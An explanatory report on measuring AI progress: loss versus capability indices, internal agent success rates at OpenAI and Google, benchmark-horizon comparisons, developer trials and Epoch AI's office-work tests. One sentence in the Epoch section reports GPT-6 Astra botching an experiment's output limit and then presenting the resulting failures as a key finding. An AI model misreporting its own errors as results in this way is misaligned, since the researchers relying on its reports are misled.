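METR found no break on the ECI or on its own METR Capability Index to match the sevenfold change in the slope of the loss, though a change that large might be expected to show up in test scores. In the two years before, scores had risen without a matching change in loss. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. The 22-point difference is more than a year and a half of progress at 14 points a year, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

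Kaplan says pretraining loss misses much of what makes a finished model capable because it describes the model before reinforcement learning, which teaches skills such as solving problems and writing code. According to Techkoll's summary of his article, large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains on the ECI but almost no change in loss. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

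Ivanov estimated the ECI gains that loss doesn't account for, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's ECI from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of that gain was independent of loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

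METR proposed a more specific explanation for OpenAI's figures in a note of 5 December 2026, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long output, for instance to reason through a problem before answering. The ECI and METR's index let models write as much as they need, so both abilities raise the score. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

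Suppose that better prediction added 2 points to the index in 2025 and 10 in 2026, while better use of long outputs added 12 and then 5. The yearly total would go from 14 to 15, with no visible break, even though the loss fell much faster than before. This requires progress in using long outputs to slow down just as progress in prediction speeds up. That would be an odd coincidence if the two were unrelated, but less odd if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from reasoning back to pretraining, which would fit gw's account.

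Anthropic's figures provide a partial check. When Kaplan published them on 4 December, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the earlier years, so the contrast with 2026 was smaller. The companies measured loss on different data, so their curves can be compared in shape but not in level.

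Researchers could test METR's explanation by giving OpenAI's older and newer models the same problems and allowing only short answers. If the explanation is right, those scores should start rising faster in early 2026, even though ECI scores did not.

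## Benchmark trends and measured work inside AI companies

Test scores and pretraining loss don't directly measure how much useful work a model can do. AI companies can measure this more directly, because their researchers use AI agents throughout the day and the companies can check how often the agents succeed. OpenAI's agents succeeded about twice as often in October 2026 as in March, but still far less often than would be expected from METR's time horizons. METR and Epoch AI have also found that models do worse at real work than would be expected from their scores, and people disagree about whether higher scores will close the gap.

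### Success rates at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI published its latest figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November 2026. In October, its agents independently completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

These tasks came from researchers' ordinary work, not from a test. OpenAI explained how it judged such tasks in September in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier reviewed the agents' sessions to estimate how long each task would take a person and to find evidence of success or failure. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If it did the same in November, the reported success rate could differ substantially from the true one. Suppose the classifier can't judge 30 of 100 tasks, and the agents succeed on 46% of the other 70. The success rate for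 all 100 could then be anywhere from 32%, if all 30 failed, to 62%, if all 30 succeeded.

The mix of tasks also changes, because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. During 2026 they gave agents more high-level and longer work, which may have held the success rate down. They probably learned which tasks suit agents, which would push the rate up. The rise from 23% to 46% is therefore only a rough measure of how much the models improved.

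Success varied widely between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. That gap is 2.42 in log-odds, while the rise from 23% to 46% over seven months was 1.05. At that pace, agents would need about 16 months to succeed at writing serving code as often as they now succeed at monitoring.

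The areas where agents are weak limit how much they can speed up a whole project. Suppose half of a project's human hours go to monitoring and half to serving code, and nobody has to check the agents' successful work. If people still have to do 21% of the monitoring and 75% of the serving code, they do 48% of the original work, and the project goes about twice as fast. Automating all of the monitoring would raise the speedup to only 2.7 times. For this reason, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

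OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents worth using. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. These amounts measure use rather than output. A more direct sign that the agents are useful is that researchers posted fewer questions in one of the company's main technical support channels. But the agents did very little high-level planning, and a person had to intervene at least once in over half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can do some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim is compatible with the low success rates because it covers well-defined tasks under human direction.

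Google was more cautious about its own research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, gives as its main findings that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, but was automating some components while people remained involved.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used both companies' data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. At an 80% success rate, he found that the time horizon implied by benchmarks was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times as long as Google's. The calculation has three steps:

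1. Take a company's model and convert its ECI score into a METR time horizon at 80% success.
2. Estimate from the company's internal data the length of task on which its agents succeed 80% of the time.
3. Divide the first horizon by the second.

Naam also converted the ECI scores of the best models on 1 September 2026 to a horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 minutes (26.7 × 60/133) and 9 minutes respectively. If the comparison for matched models uses the same 12 minutes, its factor of 33 means that benchmarks implied a horizon of about 6.6 hours for OpenAI's models.

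A horizon of 12 minutes at 80% success is consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at 2.8 hours (the geometric mean of two and four hours), has a steepness β of 0.58 and crosses 50% at about 2.1 hours. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks had almost the same steepness. Success therefore seems to fall with task length about as quickly in OpenAI's work as in METR's tests, but the horizons are much shorter in OpenAI's work.

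Naam lists three objections: the ECI may not be the best measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

Estimates of time horizons depend heavily on the choice of measure. In the formula Ho and colleagues used to relate the ECI to time horizons, a gain of five ECI points doubles the horizon, so a small error in the index becomes a large error in hours. METR's direct measurements are also much lower than Naam's converted ones. Its longest 50% horizon in November was 27 hours, and its 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was about a tenth of that model's 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the best models have an 80% horizon of about 2.7 hours, which is 13 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every measure of AI capability has this kind of problem, because none has steps of equal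 size as a thermometer does.

A lead by Anthropic can't explain the factor of 33, because both horizons in that comparison are for OpenAI's models. Such a lead could help explain the factor of 133, which compares the best models from any company with work at OpenAI. It also matters for forecasts of the whole industry, since the company furthest ahead may automate its research first. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data on its internal tasks, and Naam calls it irresponsible that the company removed the most compelling evidence from METR's report.

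Impossible tasks could make an even larger difference than the choice of measure. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in another team's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. METR's tasks are rarely impossible, because people have completed most of them. Assuming that a fixed share of OpenAI's tasks is impossible at every length, the next table shows the horizons for the remaining tasks, recalculated from the same two points.

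| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Naam's factor of 33 becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 12 minutes | 2.1 hours | 33 |
| 5% | 19 minutes | 2.6 hours | 21 |
| 10% | 30 minutes | 3.0 hours | 13 |
| 15% | 49 minutes | 3.3 hours | 8 |

The 80% horizon is sensitive because an agent that fails 10% of tasks for reasons outside its control can fail few others before its success rate drops below 80%. A comparison at 50% success would have been more robust. The factor falls to about 5 if 10% of tasks are impossible and METR's 2.7 hours is used instead of the converted ECI score.

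Even that could come from how people measured the length of the tasks. In METR's original study, contractors new to a project took 5 to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time an experienced employee would need, a task it rates at 12 minutes could count as an hour or more on METR's scale. Naam's data are good evidence that a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do 27 hours of an employee's work, but the factor of 33 is not a reliable estimate of the gap.

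Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. The March and October success rates suggest otherwise. With a β of 0.58, the gain of 1.05 in log-odds between those two months multiplies the horizon by about six, which is a doubling every 2.7 months. With a β of 1, which is closer to the value if 15% of tasks are impossible, the horizon doubles every 4.6 months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months lies between the two. Naam's figures and the success rates could both be right if most of the growth came before June, or if success rose faster on long tasks than on short ones.

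### Judgment tasks, developer trials and office work

Benchmark tasks are usually "well-defined, self-contained, and easily verified", as the newsletter Understanding AI puts it. In November 2026, METR added tasks that don't fit this description. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations and found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

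The failure to design useful evaluations is a clear weakness in a skill that AI research needs, but it doesn't mean that progress on such tasks has stopped. Models also scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3 at first, and Kinniment and colleagues found that models were getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

A randomised trial measures usefulness more directly, by comparing the same kind of work with and without AI. METR ran one in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they already knew well, and randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each of 246 tasks. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports that AI models from early 2025 slowed these developers by 19%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The trial was small and covered people who had little to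 learn from a model about their own projects. But it shows that the speed-ups researchers perceive, which AI companies often report, can be slowdowns.

METR (2026) published a follow-up in February that used more recent tools. With AI, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. But some developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back tasks they wanted to use it for. The people and tasks that would have gained most were probably missing, so the true speed-up may have been larger. This selection problem will get worse as AI becomes more useful.

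Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results in October against the standards they would apply to an employee. The two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. None of this work was good enough to accept without changes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

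In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the two newest models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, although they had the two highest ECI scores. Four other models also fell short.

A forecaster can't simply extend the trend in Epoch AI's scores, because the organisation removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If five kinds of task average 65% and a sixth reaches 100%, the average of all six is 71%, but removing the sixth returns it to 65%. The published average can therefore stay flat while AI does more of the work.

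### What scores imply about usefulness

Hong and colleagues expect usefulness to lag behind scores. AI saves little time on a task while a person still has to find and fix its mistakes, and much more once the result is good enough to use. A steady rise in scores could therefore bring a late but rapid rise in usefulness, as with long problems in which one mistake spoils the answer. For example, a model that meets each of ten independent criteria 65% of the time meets all ten in about 1% of attempts. If the rate for each criterion rises to 95%, the model meets all ten in about 60% of attempts.

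The OpenAI figures suggest that real work at OpenAI lagged METR's tests by roughly 14 to 20 months. In October 2026, its agents had a 50% horizon of about 2.1 hours on the curve above, close to the 2 hours 17 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5 in August 2025. Their 80% horizon was 12 minutes, slightly below the 15 minutes that the AI 2027 forecasters used for the best models of early 2025. If the lag stays constant, OpenAI's agents would have a 27-hour horizon on real work some time in 2028.

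Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks AI is already having a large practical effect on AI research. Under Anthropic's safety policy, AI research has dramatically accelerated if overall progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra concluded from METR's report on the company that it already had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further.

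This is weaker evidence of general usefulness than it may seem, because METR estimated the speed-up largely from Anthropic's version of the ECI. The result therefore partly shows that AI helps a company produce models with higher test scores, and it is disputed whether those scores correspond to useful work. A constant lag would also need a cause. AI may improve at different rates on tasks that programs can check and tasks that require judgment. The lag would then differ between kinds of work and might keep growing for some of them.

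Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, objects to starting from present abilities in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He accepts that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI can already do at some basic level. For tasks it can't do, he recommends reasoning from first principles about how hard they are, using facts such as how much computation the human brain performs and how much training data exists.

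Erdil's best evidence is past mistakes. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could and couldn't do, but left out programming, mathematics and image generation, which had all become important by 2025. Erdil thinks economists still make this error. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.7% to economic output in ten years. He assumed that 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, that 23% of those were worth automating, and that automating them would cut their costs by about 15% (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%). Erdil considers this estimate reasonable for a better version of the language models of the time, but it leaves out all the new things later systems will be able to do.

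To estimate the chance of human-level AI by 2030, Erdil asks how much computation developers need to discover a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. They had already used at most about 10³⁰ operations in total, and he takes 10⁴⁵ as an upper limit on what evolution could have used. He assumes the amount needed is equally likely to fall within any of the 15 factors of ten between these figures. Developers will use about a thousand times more computation by 2030, which covers 3 of the 15 and gives a 20% chance. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

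The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If 10³⁵ operations were certain to be enough, the same method would give 60% before any adjustment. Unlike a benchmark forecast, the estimate also can't be checked against yearly data. The method may be better at predicting the order in which AI masters different tasks. Erdil expected scientific reasoning to be easier for AI than perception and movement, because evolution has had much less time to make people good at scientific reasoning. The mathematical proofs of 2026 and the much shorter time horizons on tasks that involve reading a screen both fit that expectation. But models were already improving quickly at mathematics when he wrote, so this was not a very demanding test.

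The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that economic effects depend mostly on what tests leave out. Lawyers, for example, have to find out what a client wants and take responsibility for their advice, which a bar exam doesn't test. Organisations then have to change how they work, which can take decades. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations.

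OpenAI's data support the first part of this argument. The company has strong reasons to adopt its own agents quickly, so slow adoption can't explain why the agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Something in the work must be harder than the tests. The argument also fits the facts that radiologists do more than read images and that maintainers would reject many SWE-bench solutions.

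But AI may be able to do the parts of work that tests leave out. The success rate on OpenAI's real tasks doubled in seven months, and Epoch AI now uses AI for one task that its staff used to do. AI companies' revenue in 2025 also grew far faster than forecasters expected, though the same forecasters predicted test scores fairly accurately. Customers evidently found more use for the models than they had assumed. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that revenue measures what people pay for AI, not how much more they produce with it, and that AI companies are unusually easy to automate. Their work is almost entirely digital, their staff build the tools, and a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone. A hospital or a court would have to check an agent's work much more carefully, so the same success rate would save it less time.
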